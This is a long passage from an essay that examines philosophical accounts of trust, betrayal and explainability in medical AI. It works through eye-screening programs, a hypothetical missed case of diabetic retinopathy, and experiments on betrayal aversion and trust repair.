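An ophthalmologist whose clinic has just installed a program for grading photographs might spend the first few months grading every photograph herself and comparing her grade with the program's. She learns how often it errs and that it struggles with patients who have cataracts. At this stage she only relies on it. Once she learns nothing new from the comparisons, she stops making them and accepts the program's grades. She now has what Ferrario, Loi and Viganò call *simple trust*. If she also believes she was right to stop, perhaps because an audit of 500 photographs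 supports her decision, she has *reflective trust*, as Zanotti and colleagues explain the term. The most complete form is *paradigmatic trust*, which Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe as relying on a system without monitoring it while also considering it trustworthy.

Researchers can observe this sort of trust by counting how often the ophthalmologist opens a photograph before accepting its grade, which they couldn't do for a belief about goodwill. The definition also avoids treating the program as a person, because simple trust is a fact about the user. For the same reason, simple trust doesn't show that the program is any good. A family doctor who can't read retinal photographs can't check the camera's results. If she accepts every result from the first day, she has simple trust in the camera, and she would have it even if the camera were useless.

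Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should need constant monitoring. Most people rely on a bridge without inspecting it. The burglar example raises the same difficulty. If Stan is so sure of Jane's routine that he stops watching her house, he meets the definition of simple trust. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò could accept that result, but they would then give up the contrast between trust and reliance that started the argument.

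Nickel objects that if a doctor's trust is only simple trust, meaning reduced checking, she can blame only herself when it proves unwise. Suppose the maker had advertised the program for patients with cataracts, knowing that it failed on them. The ophthalmologist would have a grievance against the maker that reduced checking doesn't explain. Ordinary rules against false advertising might explain it, so the objection doesn't refute the idea of simple trust. It does show that simple trust describes only part of the relationship between a doctor and a product.

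The definition also does not settle whether anyone should trust AI. Hanhart and Zohar use a very similar one to argue that clinicians should not trust an individual result. A sensible hospital might let its doctors stop rereading photographs while a colleague audits a sample every month. The doctors would then have simple trust in the program, while the hospital would still only rely on it.

### Trust as handing over a question

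Nickel tries to keep the moral side of trust without attributing a mind to the program. In his view, a clinician trusts an AI application when she is disposed to give it *discretionary authority* over a question that matters in practice, because she predicts that it will answer well and thinks it ought to, since that is its function. Discretionary authority is the authority to settle a question that no rule has settled in advance. Baier had already noted that trust usually leaves some decisions to the trustee, within limits. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple oversteps those limits and acts in an untrustworthy way, even if he means well. The expert panel described by Starke and colleagues adopted a simplified version of the idea of discretionary authority as its minimal definition of trust.

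Trusting a program requires both giving it the authority to decide and expecting it to perform well. A doctor who lets a program decide only because she has no other option doesn't trust it, and neither does a doctor who expects it to perform well but has no use for it.

A family doctor who screens with IDx-DR lets the program decide whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy. According to Nickel, the program then becomes "the object, but not the bearer" of a moral obligation. It ought to do something, but the people who designed and deployed it have the duty to see that it does, and they owe that duty to the doctor. They took it on by inviting her trust. Some do this deliberately. Nickel cites advice to developers that presenting an AI as a humanoid or a loyal pet will help people start to trust it. Displaying "negative" on a screen is a plainer invitation, because it presents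 something as true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, trusting what another person says involves optimism that the speaker is living up to expectations, for instance by knowing that what she says is true. Nickel thinks similar norms apply to a program's statements, although people don't confuse them with human ones.

Most doctors will never meet the developers. Nickel compares them to a customer who, stuck at home in quarantine, comes to trust whoever delivers the parcels without knowing whether it is one person or several. The doctor trusts the developers through the application, rather as a listener forms a judgement of a composer through the music. He offers four questions for deciding whether such trust is sound. For the eye camera, they work out like this:

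- *Over what question does the clinician give the program authority?* Whether this patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy. The question does not include glaucoma, or whether the patient's eyes are healthy in general.
- *Are there good reasons for giving it?* The trial is one. Another is practical: an examination during a diabetes visit reaches people who would not have gone to a specialist.
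- *Are those reasons available to the clinician?* Only if someone has shown her the trial results and any local audit. Nickel adds that her trust is unsound if managers also use the system for something she doesn't know about and wouldn't endorse, such as comparing doctors' performance.
- *Does the authority have proper limits?* It does not if the doctor lets a negative result overrule a patient's report of a shadow in her vision, or if she gradually loses the habit of asking about symptoms.

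The questions are useful even to someone who rejects the theory behind them. Durán and Pozzi object that the theory leaves unclear whom or what the doctor trusts. If the developers bear all the obligations, the doctor seems to be trusting them rather than the system, a possibility Nickel leaves open. The way an eye camera works gives the objection some support. The people who chose its threshold exercised discretion in the sense that a doctor does, but the finished program only applies that fixed threshold and fixed parameters.

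### Trusting the people behind the program

Margit Sutrop takes the simpler view that trust in AI is trust in the people who develop, deploy and use it. Durán and Pozzi object that many systems learn and adapt, so their engineers can't always foresee what they will do. This objection matters less for a program that assesses eye photographs and whose parameters no longer change, though even its makers can't say in advance which photographs it will get wrong. A company can still commit to testing the program honestly and to reporting and correcting faults, and people can trust it to do so.

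Other philosophers prefer to speak of trust in the whole network of people and machines. Ryan discusses a version of this idea using the example of an airline. A passenger who gets bad service can resent the airline without resenting any particular member of staff, and trusting the airline doesn't mean trusting each of its parts, least of all its software. Fei Song, replying to Kelp and Simion, proposes that people can and should trust a network if its human members are trustworthy and its machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion answer that a network can treat a group unjustly even when every person in it means well and every machine works. Optum's software comes close to such a case, since it could predict costs accurately and still disadvantage Black patients without anyone at the hospital wishing them harm.

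Moving trust from the program to an organisation also raises the question of whether the organisation can be trusted or only relied on. Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups* that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance did not carry over to them. If she was right, a patient might be able to trust the nurse who takes the photograph and the engineer who tested the software, but only rely on the hospital and the company. For most purposes this need not matter, because a hospital, unlike a program, can sign a contract, appoint someone to investigate a complaint and pay compensation. A patient can hold it to these commitments whether she trusts it or only relies on it.

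### Intentions built into a machine

*Intentional machines* (2022) disputes the claim that AI systems have nothing like intentions, arguing that they carry "technically mediated intentions". Its first author, Georg Starke, also led the expert panel's report. The paper divides trust in medical AI into reliability, competence and intentions. Durán and Pozzi explain that reliability here means freedom from malfunction and competence means valid and accurate predictions.

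Starke and his co-authors model a machine's intentions on a door key once used in Berlin, which the sociologist Bruno Latour made famous. A person can't take the key out without locking the door, so the key helps to enforce the rule that residents must lock up. Starke and his co-authors count the key as an agent in a very weak sense, and argue that if a key can be an agent, an AI system can too. People have less reason to trust a program's intentions if it discriminates, and more if it is interpretable.

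The threshold in an eye program can reflect such intentions. Suppose two companies sell equally capable networks. One sets a low threshold because it wants to miss as few cases as possible, and the other sets a high one because an insurer wants fewer specialist visits. Both networks would have the same AUROC, so this measure of overall accuracy wouldn't show the difference, but a patient who learned why each company had chosen its threshold would have good reason to prefer the first.

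But the intentions belong to the companies. If the landlord in Berlin changed his mind about locked doors, the key would still enforce the old rule. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can support the expectations and responsibility that trust involves. Inferring intentions from effects is also risky. Optum's software discriminated whether or not anyone intended it to. A patient harmed by such software needs to know what was wrong with the measure, and talk of the machine's intentions could lead her to look for a motive nobody had.

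### Trustworthiness as doing what a thing is for

Kelp and Simion analyse trustworthiness before trust. On their account, someone is trustworthy to do a task if she is disposed to meet her obligations to do it. A parent who reliably meets his obligation to collect the children from school is trustworthy to collect them, whatever he feels about it. Programs have no obligations in the usual sense, but Kelp and Simion argue that things with functions are also subject to norms. A heart, for example, ought to beat at a certain rate and pump blood. Similarly, an AI system is more trustworthy the more strongly it is disposed to fulfil its functions in the way its designers intended.

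The norm applies only when the thing is functioning normally in normal conditions. Kelp and Simion use this qualification to answer Dong-yong Choi, who denied that having a function creates an obligation. A satnav that nobody installs in a car guides no one, but it violates no norm. Similarly, IDx-DR is no less trustworthy for missing glaucoma, which it was not built to find, or for failing to grade a completely black photograph.

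The theory conflicts with the common view that trust always carries a risk of betrayal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses while noting some dissent. Kelp and Simion think Hawley's sandwich example counts against this view. The example distinguishes trust from reliance by whether people expect that someone should do something or only that he will. People can also expect that a program should do something, because it has a function. So either a program can betray them, or trust doesn't require a risk of betrayal. Kelp and Simion add that people constantly say they trust their cars, and that a philosopher who considers betrayal essential to trust has to explain why all of them are mistaken.

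Car owners may just be using "trust" loosely, as Durán and Pozzi suggest. Even so, Kelp and Simion's theory makes a useful distinction, since it holds that a trustworthy party isn't always one that people ought to trust. If a practical joker surrounded an honest man with false evidence of dishonesty, the man would still be trustworthy, but it would be wrong to trust him. Similarly, an eye program with excellent but unpublished results may be trustworthy in their sense, but a hospital that hasn't seen the results shouldn't trust it.

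J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raise a more damaging objection. YouTube's recommender system has the function of keeping people watching. It might do that perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and the theory would then appear to count it as perfectly trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that it is trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories, since that isn't its function. This reply is consistent, but it makes the verdict depend on how one describes the function. Optum's software may have been trustworthy if its function was to predict costs, but it was not if its function was to find the patients who most needed help. A company defending its product would choose the first description, even though patients cared about the second.

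"Normal conditions" can be stretched in the same way. The cameras in the Boston clinics often failed to get a readable picture. If the maker may classify small pupils and cloudy lenses as abnormal conditions, its program will still count as trustworthy however many patients leave without a result. A hospital that uses this theory should therefore write down the program's function and normal conditions before it looks at the results.

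Kelp and Simion also argue on practical grounds that a theory of trustworthiness ought to allow that AI can be trustworthy. AI can save lives by diagnosing cancer, they say, and people may refuse to rely on it unless they trust it. This argument is weak. It would be convenient if patients trusted good programs, but that doesn't show that trust is the right attitude, and a patient might well accept an AI examination after hearing how often the program is correct.

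### "Trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI"

The dispute extends beyond philosophy into policy. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which later influenced the EU's AI Act. The group wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations around it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Ryan and Hatherley both prefer the term "reliable AI", and Ryan would keep "trustworthy" for organisations and the people in them. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, records another suggestion, that doctors should aim for "confidence" in AI, meaning a belief that what has happened before will happen again.

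Zanotti and colleagues defend the term "trustworthy AI" by pointing to what it covers in the guidelines. These list seven requirements, and accuracy falls under only one of them, technical robustness and safety. The others are human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability. Zanotti and colleagues fear that "reliable" would leave out all six. They propose to treat trust in people and trust in AI as separate notions that share a core. In both, the trustor is vulnerable and the trustee must be reliable, but reliability is not enough. Trust in people may also require goodwill or moral obligation, while trust in AI also requires features such as fairness and respect for the user's autonomy.

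One of the examples partly undermines the case. Some programs that detect skin cancer perform much worse on dark skin. This is unfair, but it is also a problem of reliability, and a hospital would discover it by checking how reliable the program is for each group of patients. Privacy and accountability are different because a hospital can't learn from accuracy figures, however detailed, whether a company sells the photographs or who will answer a complaint.

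The choice of word affects what a clinic has to find out. If it tells patients that its eye camera is "reliable", they can ask at what task, for which patients and how often, and the clinic needs figures to answer them. If it says "trustworthy", patients may hear a promise, and it isn't clear who made it. It is better to call the program "reliable" and name the people who have taken responsibility for everything else. A leaflet could state that the program found about 87 of every 100 people with the disease in its trial, that it doesn't check for glaucoma, and that a named nurse at the clinic will book the specialist appointment and deal with any problem. If the clinic has no nurse to name, nobody has taken responsibility for those tasks, and a more accurate program wouldn't change that.

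## Working out what betrayal means when a medical AI fails

A patient may lose her sight whether a program or a doctor misses her eye disease, but the two failures can call for different responses. She can be disappointed when something she only relied on fails, but she is betrayed when someone she trusted breaks a commitment to her. Baier drew this contrast in 1986, and many later accounts of trust kept it.

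Ryan's examples of disappointment are a usually reliable computer that won't turn on, an office lift that is out of order, and a dog that tears up the couch when left alone at home. The person affected might be annoyed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed. The dog is the hardest case because it acts on its own wishes and its owner may scold it, but it never promised to leave the couch alone.

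Disappointment in this sense can be severe, as when a patient goes blind after a program's error, and betrayal can be trivial, as when someone gives away a friend's unimportant secret.

On some accounts, betrayal doesn't have to be deliberate. Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, note that some researchers require an intention to betray for selfish reasons, while others don't require any human intention. Ryan's example of a friend who reveals a secret when drunk suggests a position in between. The friend didn't plan to tell, but he could have drunk less. If betrayal means breaking a commitment that one could have kept, it can include carelessness but not bad luck. On that definition, a doctor betrays her patient if she promises to read a test result and never opens it, but not if a letter she sent burns in a postal depot.

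### The argument from betrayal

Ryan uses this contrast to argue that nobody can trust an AI system. The argument has three premises:

1. A person can trust something only if it could betray her.
2. Something can betray her only if it has a commitment to her that it could keep.
3. An AI system has no commitments.

It follows that an AI system can't betray anyone, and so nobody can trust it.

The claim that AI has no commitments holds for a program that grades retinal photographs, since the program applies fixed parameters and a fixed threshold. Ryan discusses a harder case, in which Herman Tavani imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani tells the robot to run a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital. It refuses, and he feels let down. But he concedes that calling this betrayal would be unfair, because the robot's code left it no freedom to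 do anything else.

Chatbots can produce sentences that look like commitments. In one experiment described below, an AI doctor's message includes the words "I'll always be here with you". The company running such a chatbot could withdraw it the next day, and the chatbot couldn't prevent this. If anyone has made a promise, it is the company that chose to show patients those words.

Kelp and Simion challenge the claim that betrayal requires a commitment. If failing to do what one ought to do is enough for betrayal, then a program that fails at its function can betray people. But this standard would count too many failures as betrayals. A lift ought to work and a heart ought to pump blood, yet hardly anyone would say, except as a figure of speech, that a broken lift betrays the office workers or that a failing heart betrays its owner. These cases seem to lack someone who took on the task and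 can answer for not doing it.

The most doubtful premise is that trust requires the possibility of betrayal. It implies that Kelp and Simion's car owners are all mistaken when they say they trust their cars. Anyone who defends the premise therefore needs an *error theory*, an explanation of why people so regularly believe something false.

The owners may simply be using the word loosely, as Durán and Pozzi suggest. People also say that a car "doesn't want to start" without believing it has wishes. But if so, the argument shows only that philosophers should use the word more strictly than drivers do, and it gives a patient no reason to rely less on an accurate program.

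Kelp and Simion have another, less successful reply to Fei Song's objection that if programs can be trustworthy, people can trust them, and programs can then betray people. They argue that trustworthiness doesn't always make trust permissible. Their example is an honest man whom a practical joker has made look dishonest. It would be wrong to trust him, but still possible, and Song's objection requires only that trust be possible.

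So the people and organisations around a retina program can betray a patient, but the program itself cannot, whether or not "trust" is the right word for her attitude to it.

### How a program's failure exposes its makers to blame

On Nickel's account, makers who invite a doctor to trust a program owe it to her to make sure it does its job. If they advertised it as reliable for that job and it isn't, moral blame may be appropriate. Nickel says they also commit to taking due care towards the patient, who may never have heard of them.

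On this approach, not every error means that someone is to blame. A company that advertises a sensitivity of 87% has told its customers to expect about 13 misses in every 100 patients with the disease, so one miss is not evidence that it misled anyone. The company is to blame if the figure was false or came from patients who were easier to diagnose than the clinic's, or if it learned of a fault and kept quiet. Ryan reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his view, when an AI system's decision harms someone, any breach of trust is by the developers or users who failed to put adequate safeguards in place.

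*Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of interview research, found that patients were often unsure whether developers, hospitals or clinicians would answer for an error, and that this made them uneasy about AI. But one patient was certain: "The AI is not responsible; that’s just a tool." Norwegian participants in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* wanted a health professional to give a second opinion on an AI assessment, partly because a person is easier to hold accountable than a machine.

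### Feeling betrayed by a safety product

Feeling betrayed is poor evidence of betrayal. A person can feel betrayed when nobody has betrayed her, or be betrayed without knowing it, for example if a company hides a fault in its software. The feeling still matters because it changes what people choose.

Koehler and Gershoff (2011) studied feelings of betrayal towards products meant to protect people in *Safety First?*. Time's *Why People Reject Things That Keep Them Safe* describes how they offered volunteers a choice between two cars with air bags. In the first car, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying from the crash. In the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance of dying because of the air bag. In 10,000 serious accidents with each car, 200 drivers of the first would die and 101 drivers of the second, one of them because of the air bag.

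When the extra death came from the force of the air bag opening, participants were more likely to choose the first car, although it was nearly twice as dangerous. Koehler and Gershoff call this *betrayal aversion*. It was weaker when the extra death came from an air bag that failed to open. Across five experiments, each with 120 to 246 people, it also weakened when participants saw graphs of the risks or positive images, or chose for someone else.

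Vaccines carry a similar risk, since in rare cases they cause the harm they are meant to prevent. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports a survey experiment in which more than a third of 888 US residents had betrayal-averse preferences, which lowered vaccine acceptance by 8% to 26%.

A retina program that misses disease is like an air bag that fails to open, while a program that recommends a fatal dose of a drug is like an air bag that kills someone by opening. Koehler and Gershoff didn't test medical AI, but if their air-bag results carry over to it, patients will object more to the dosing program even when the overall risks are equal. Hospitals may not anticipate this, because they choose for other people, and participants were less averse to betrayal when choosing for others.

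Koehler and Gershoff also defended the aversion in *betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005), a reply to Cass Sunstein, who had explained many moral judgements as mental shortcuts. It does seem reasonable to resent theft by a guard more than theft by a stranger, and to demand a heavier punishment for it. Aimone and colleagues report that people in Koehler and Gershoff's earlier research judged treason a worse betrayal by an army officer than by an orchestra conductor, because the officer had a duty to protect the country. But punishing the guard may deter other guards, whereas rejecting the safer car has no deterrent effect on air bags and nearly doubles the driver's own risk of death.

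Economists' experiments on betrayal aversion with money seem to point the other way. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, asked people in six countries how likely a good outcome had to be before they would take a gamble. People were less willing to take risks when another person decided the outcome than when chance did. Aimone and colleagues asked 56 students in the United States about both situations. About 45% demanded better odds from a person, 32% demanded better odds from chance, and 23% demanded the same odds from both. The average difference was small: students required a 53.5% chance of a fair return from a person and 49.4% from a lottery. The review *Trust Games and Beyond* describes another experiment, in which people took the risk in 63% of rounds when a computer decided at random and in 49% when a person had decided, although men accounted for the effect.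 The review also cites an experiment with contrary results.

The air-bag experiments are probably a better guide to how patients would see an eye program than these games are, because an eye program, like an air bag, is meant to protect people, and the lotteries were not. The games might otherwise suggest that patients would rather take their chances with a program than with a doctor who could betray them.

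### Reactions to errors by AI and by doctors

Recent experiments confirm that errors by medical AI damage trust, but they provide less evidence on whether people judge AI more harshly than doctors. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, recruited 512 people through a Chinese survey platform. Participants imagined asking an AI doctor about fish oil supplements and getting advice that conflicted with what they already knew. Their average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 7, a large drop for a conversation about a food supplement. But the study did not test how people would react to a human doctor who gave the same advice, and more than 90% of the participants were aged 20 to 39.

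Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology it's trust* reports research in which people attributed more responsibility, and were more likely to take legal action, when a harmful event in a hospital involved AI than when the same event involved only a human doctor. This doesn't show that they felt betrayed by the software, because software can't be sued. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, which summarises earlier research, notes that institutions attract more blame after harm involving AI. It also cites surveys in which the public mostly held doctors responsible for such harm, while doctors more often named developers and institutions. Mock jurors, however, did not judge doctors more harshly for following AI advice that matched the standard of care.

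*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports studies in which an AI assistant detected and corrected a human expert's mistakes. One study was set in medicine, where the expert was a technician, and another in advising. The mistakes lowered ratings of the expert's integrity and benevolence as well as their expertise. This suggests that people read bad character into a human error that may have been only a lapse of skill. Trust in the AI changed comparatively little, but the AI had made no mistake, so this result is not evidence that people forgive AI more easily.

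Clinicians can also overreact to errors. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found studies in which trust fell sharply after people saw an AI system make errors, even though its performance had stayed within the expected range. They would have better reason to lose trust if the errors were more frequent than the trials predicted, or all occurred in the same type of patient.

### care.data and the breach of trust by institutions

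Institutions can betray patients even when no program malfunctions. In 2013, care.data, a scheme to let family doctors' patient records be used for research and other purposes, became controversial in England. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) recount in *Before and beyond trust* that people objected to the growing commercialisation of health care, doubted that the companies involved were committed to the public good, and feared for their privacy. The scheme was rejected and withdrawn.

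Officials and researchers often cite care.data as a warning of how much damage losing public trust can do. Kerasidou and colleagues think this account leaves out the institutions' failure to take people's views seriously. The institutions had made the decisions on the public's behalf without involving it, and publicity could not repair that.

The scheme meets the conditions for betrayal fairly well. Patients had told their doctors private things to get treatment, relying on the health service's promise of confidentiality. The institutions could have asked patients before deciding on new uses. Making plans for other people's secrets without properly consulting them was already wrong, although the breach may have been less serious because medical research benefits patients and the scheme was withdrawn before it did much damage. Many people had never trusted the companies, which could therefore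 have harmed these people without betraying them.

Kerasidou and colleagues conclude that governments should stop asking the public to trust medical AI and instead make it safe to rely on. They want binding rules, independent oversight and penalties, so that companies behave well out of self-interest. People who rely on a party without trusting it need to know who is accountable if it fails them, and in 2021 English law did not make this clear. Kerasidou and colleagues cite legal scholars who found that gaps in the law seemed to protect technology companies and leave clinicians accountable for defects in the AI they used.

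Clear rules would help patients whichever theory of trust is correct, but patients would still need some trust because few of them can check whether a regulator enforces the rules. Joanna Bryson argues that holding designers accountable would make trust unnecessary. Nickel replies that accountability can support trust instead of replacing it, just as a passenger may calmly get into a driverless car because the manufacturer will have to answer for a crash.

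### A missed case of retinopathy

Suppose an eye camera at a family doctor's clinic clears a woman of 52 with diabetes. Nine months later her vision blurs, and an ophthalmologist finds advanced retinopathy that earlier treatment would probably have slowed. An investigation establishes the following facts:

- The photograph was readable, but the program gave it a score just below the threshold for referral.
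- Three other clinics had told the maker that the program missed disease in patients with early cataracts, which she has. The maker told neither the hospital nor the regulator.
- The hospital that runs the clinic had promised in a leaflet that a specialist would recheck a sample of negative results every month. It stopped after two months to save money.
- The family doctor passed on the result correctly, warned the patient that the test can miss disease, and told her to come back if her sight changed.
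- The regulator had examined the trial data properly and had received no reports of faults.

| Party | Commitment | Broken? | Apt response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | None, though its function was to detect the disease | No, but it failed at its function | Disappointment |
| Maker | To warn the hospital and the regulator of faults | Yes, knowingly | Betrayal, on the part of the hospital and regulator, and blame from the patient |
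| Hospital | To have a specialist recheck a sample of results | Yes, to save money | Betrayal, on the part of the patient |
| Family doctor | To pass on the result with its limits and respond to symptoms | No | Disappointment at most |
| Regulator | To examine the evidence and act on reported faults | No | Disappointment, unless it ignored other warnings |

The patient can blame the maker even if she has never heard of it, because it put her at risk by hiding a fault. Whether it also betrayed her depends on whether she trusted it. Nickel's example of a customer who trusts an unseen delivery driver shows that she could trust the company without having met anyone from it. If the company's brochure in the waiting room had invited her to depend on the camera, and she did, she could reasonably say that the company betrayed her.

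The hospital's broken promise may not have caused her loss, since a monthly sample might never have included her photograph. The hospital still betrayed her, because she relied partly on a check that nobody was carrying out when she agreed to the examination. A court deciding on compensation would probably care more about what caused the loss.

Nobody would have betrayed her if the maker had received no reports and the hospital had kept up its checks. Her case would then be one of the misses that the trial led everyone to expect. She would have lost just as much sight, but it would be appropriate to feel disappointed and to ask whether a lower threshold would be worth the extra referrals.

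### Repairing trust after an error

The best way to repair trust depends on what went wrong. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity. After a failure of competence, it helps to explain the cause and show that one knows how to correct it, but a failure of integrity calls for something else. The study treats errors by algorithms as typically failures of competence, which fits the program that missed the woman's retinopathy. The maker's failure was one of integrity, because it knew about the fault and hid it. After a technical explanation of cataracts and image quality, the hospital would still wonder what else the company had hidden.

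Chen and colleagues tested ways of repairing trust in their AI doctor. After the bad advice, each participant saw one of eight follow-up conversations. Each conversation attributed the error either to the system retrieving wrong information or to the user supplying too little. It then offered either detailed advice or sympathy, and it appeared either beside a humanlike doctor or in a plain chat window. Average trust rose from 3.19 to 3.88, recovering only about a third of the trust lost after the error.

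Accepting responsibility, offering sympathy and having a humanlike appearance each raised trust slightly on average. But trust was highest (4.38) when a humanlike doctor blamed the user and then offered sympathy, and lowest (3.36) when the plain chat window blamed the user and offered facts. A company that wanted only to regain trust might therefore give its chatbot a humanlike appearance and have it blame the patient, then offer sympathy. This would not make the chatbot's next piece of advice more accurate. The experiment had no group that saw the error without any follow-up, so part of the recovery may have come from asking the question again.

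In *Who Should Address Healthcare Institutional Betrayal and How?*, Richie, Langhinrichsen-Rohling and colleagues (2026) asked 191 American students to imagine a medical visit for headaches or stomach pain at which staff played down their symptoms and made it hard to complain. The visit involved no AI. Each student then read about one of three responses, or about no attempt at repair, and rated how far this had restored the relationship, on a scale from 6 to 30.

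| Response | Average repair score |
|---|---|
| The organisation changes its practices because of the complaint | 20.4 |
| The clinician apologises | 19.0 |
| An administrator apologises | 16.3 |
| No attempt at repair | 9.9 |

Organisational change and the clinician's apology both did better than the administrator's apology, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Organisational change did more to reduce the students' expectation of bad treatment. Only the clinician's apology left students significantly less inclined to avoid health care than the group that got no repair. Trust rose slightly even in the group that got no repair, which supports the suspicion about Chen's results. The students were only imagining a betrayal, and trust may be harder to restore in people who have actually lost some of their sight.

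A program can't offer either remedy, but its maker can retrain it and a hospital can change how staff use it. In the retinopathy case, the hospital could restart the monthly checks, recall other patients with cataracts and publish what it finds. The family doctor could apologise on the hospital's behalf, and the students' answers suggest that this might win back about as much trust as the reforms. But if the hospital only apologised, the next patient with cataracts would face the same risk.

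## Deciding what has to be understood, and by whom

The hospital in the retinopathy case could have protected its patient if it had known that the program missed disease in people with early cataracts. It did not need to know how the program's parameters caused the error, though the maker's engineers would have needed to know much more to correct it. People who call for "explainable" or "interpretable" medical AI often don't say who should understand what, partly because these words have no settled meaning.

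### Words that change meaning between papers

*Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers on AI in emergency care. Of these, 29 raised transparency, explainability, interpretability or explicability, mostly without distinguishing between them. The papers used all four words for the broad concern of whether practitioners and patients can understand well enough how a decision comes about.

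Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies and found similarly loose use of terms. Some researchers call a model transparent because it is simple, like a short decision tree, while others use the word for a deep neural network with a heatmap, an added picture marking the parts of a scan that most influenced the result. Fotopoulos and colleagues adopt the most common distinction, in which interpretability is a passive property of a model and explainability is the active giving of reasons.

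Other authors distinguish these terms differently. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Linardatos and colleagues connect interpretability with an intuitive sense of how inputs lead to outputs, and explainability with a model's internal logic. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) adopts the definitions of Combi and colleagues, who call a system interpretable if users can intuit the cause of a decision, and understandable if they can find out how the system works. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) holds that every neural network is already explainable, and that interpreting means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

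Suppose a company adds a heatmap to a neural network that grades retinal photographs. Whether the product is interpretable or explainable depends on whose definitions the buyer uses:

| Definitions | Interpretable? | Explainable? |
|---|---|---|
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | No, because nobody can follow the network itself | Yes, because the heatmap offers a reason |
| Linardatos and colleagues | To some extent, because the heatmap links parts of the photograph to the result | No, because the internal logic is still hidden |
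| Erasmus and colleagues | Yes, if the heatmap makes an existing explanation easier to understand | Yes, even without the heatmap |

The choice of words could affect what the law requires. According to Fotopoulos and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) describes the same law as requiring systems to explain their reasoning process. A clinic might satisfy the milder reading with clear instructions and good error figures, but the stricter one would rule out a camera that only displays "refer".

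In the common usage, which this report follows, a heatmap can make an opaque system explainable without making it interpretable. *Transparency* means openness about a system's data, design, testing and limits, and a company can be open or secretive about these whether or not anyone can follow how the model works.

Interpretability also comes in degrees. Anyone can apply the rule "refer every patient who has had diabetes for more than fifteen years" in their head. A scoring sheet of 200 items is too long for that, but each item still has a clear meaning. The neural network is also too complex to work through mentally, and its individual parts have no clear meaning.

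### Explaining a network and making the explanation easier

Erasmus and colleagues think that many demands for explainable AI are really demands for something else. They argue that four of the best-known theories of explanation that philosophers of science have developed since the 1940s apply to neural networks as they do to anything else. Their example is a network that researchers in Boston trained to sort mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer.

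- *Deduction from a law.* A steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract steel and someone has brought a magnet close. Similarly, the network's parameters, the pixel values and the rule that an image goes into the most probable class together entail that this mammogram counts as "dense".
- *Statistical explanation.* A mutation that makes breast cancer more likely helps to explain why a patient has it. Similarly, training on 41,479 mammograms helps to explain why the network agreed with experts on 87% of test images when it only had to separate dense from non-dense tissue.
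- *Causal processes.* Headphones cancel noise because one sound wave meets another with the opposite phase. In the network, signals pass from layer to layer and combine until they produce a result.
- *Mechanism.* Biologists explain how a cell makes protein by listing the parts involved and what each does. An engineer can do the same for the network's layers and connections.

The argument then turns on complexity:

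1. Facts explain a result if they stand in the right relation to it, for example if the result follows from them by deduction.
2. Adding more true and relevant facts doesn't destroy this relation. A deduction with millions of premises is still a deduction.
3. So a network does not become less explainable as it becomes more complex.
4. Understanding requires an explanation and also a person who can grasp it, and complexity makes explanations harder to grasp.
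5. If accurate networks have to be complex, the price is therefore paid in understanding, not in explainability.

On this view, people need *interpretation*, which replaces an explanation with one that is easier to understand. One method is to cover fewer cases. Suppose a network has learned to turn any number into its absolute value, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. Someone who uses only positive numbers can replace the function |*x*| with the simpler rule "the output equals the input". This rule is right for 3 but wrong for −3. An explanation of one patient's result is also local, so it may not hold for the next patient.

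An engineer can also approximate the network's output *f*(*x*) for a photograph *x* with a simpler function *g*(*x*), chosen so that the squared differences (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² have a small total across all photographs. The simpler function could still be badly wrong about a small group, such as patients with cataracts, because their photographs contribute little to the total.

Some philosophers object that an explanation has to suit its audience, and that a list of parameters nobody can grasp explains nothing. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people often have an explanation before they understand it, as students do. But a student may eventually grasp a hard proof, whereas nobody will ever grasp 22 million parameters. Whichever side is right about the word "explanation", people in such a case have the facts but don't understand them.

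### Simplifications that are true enough

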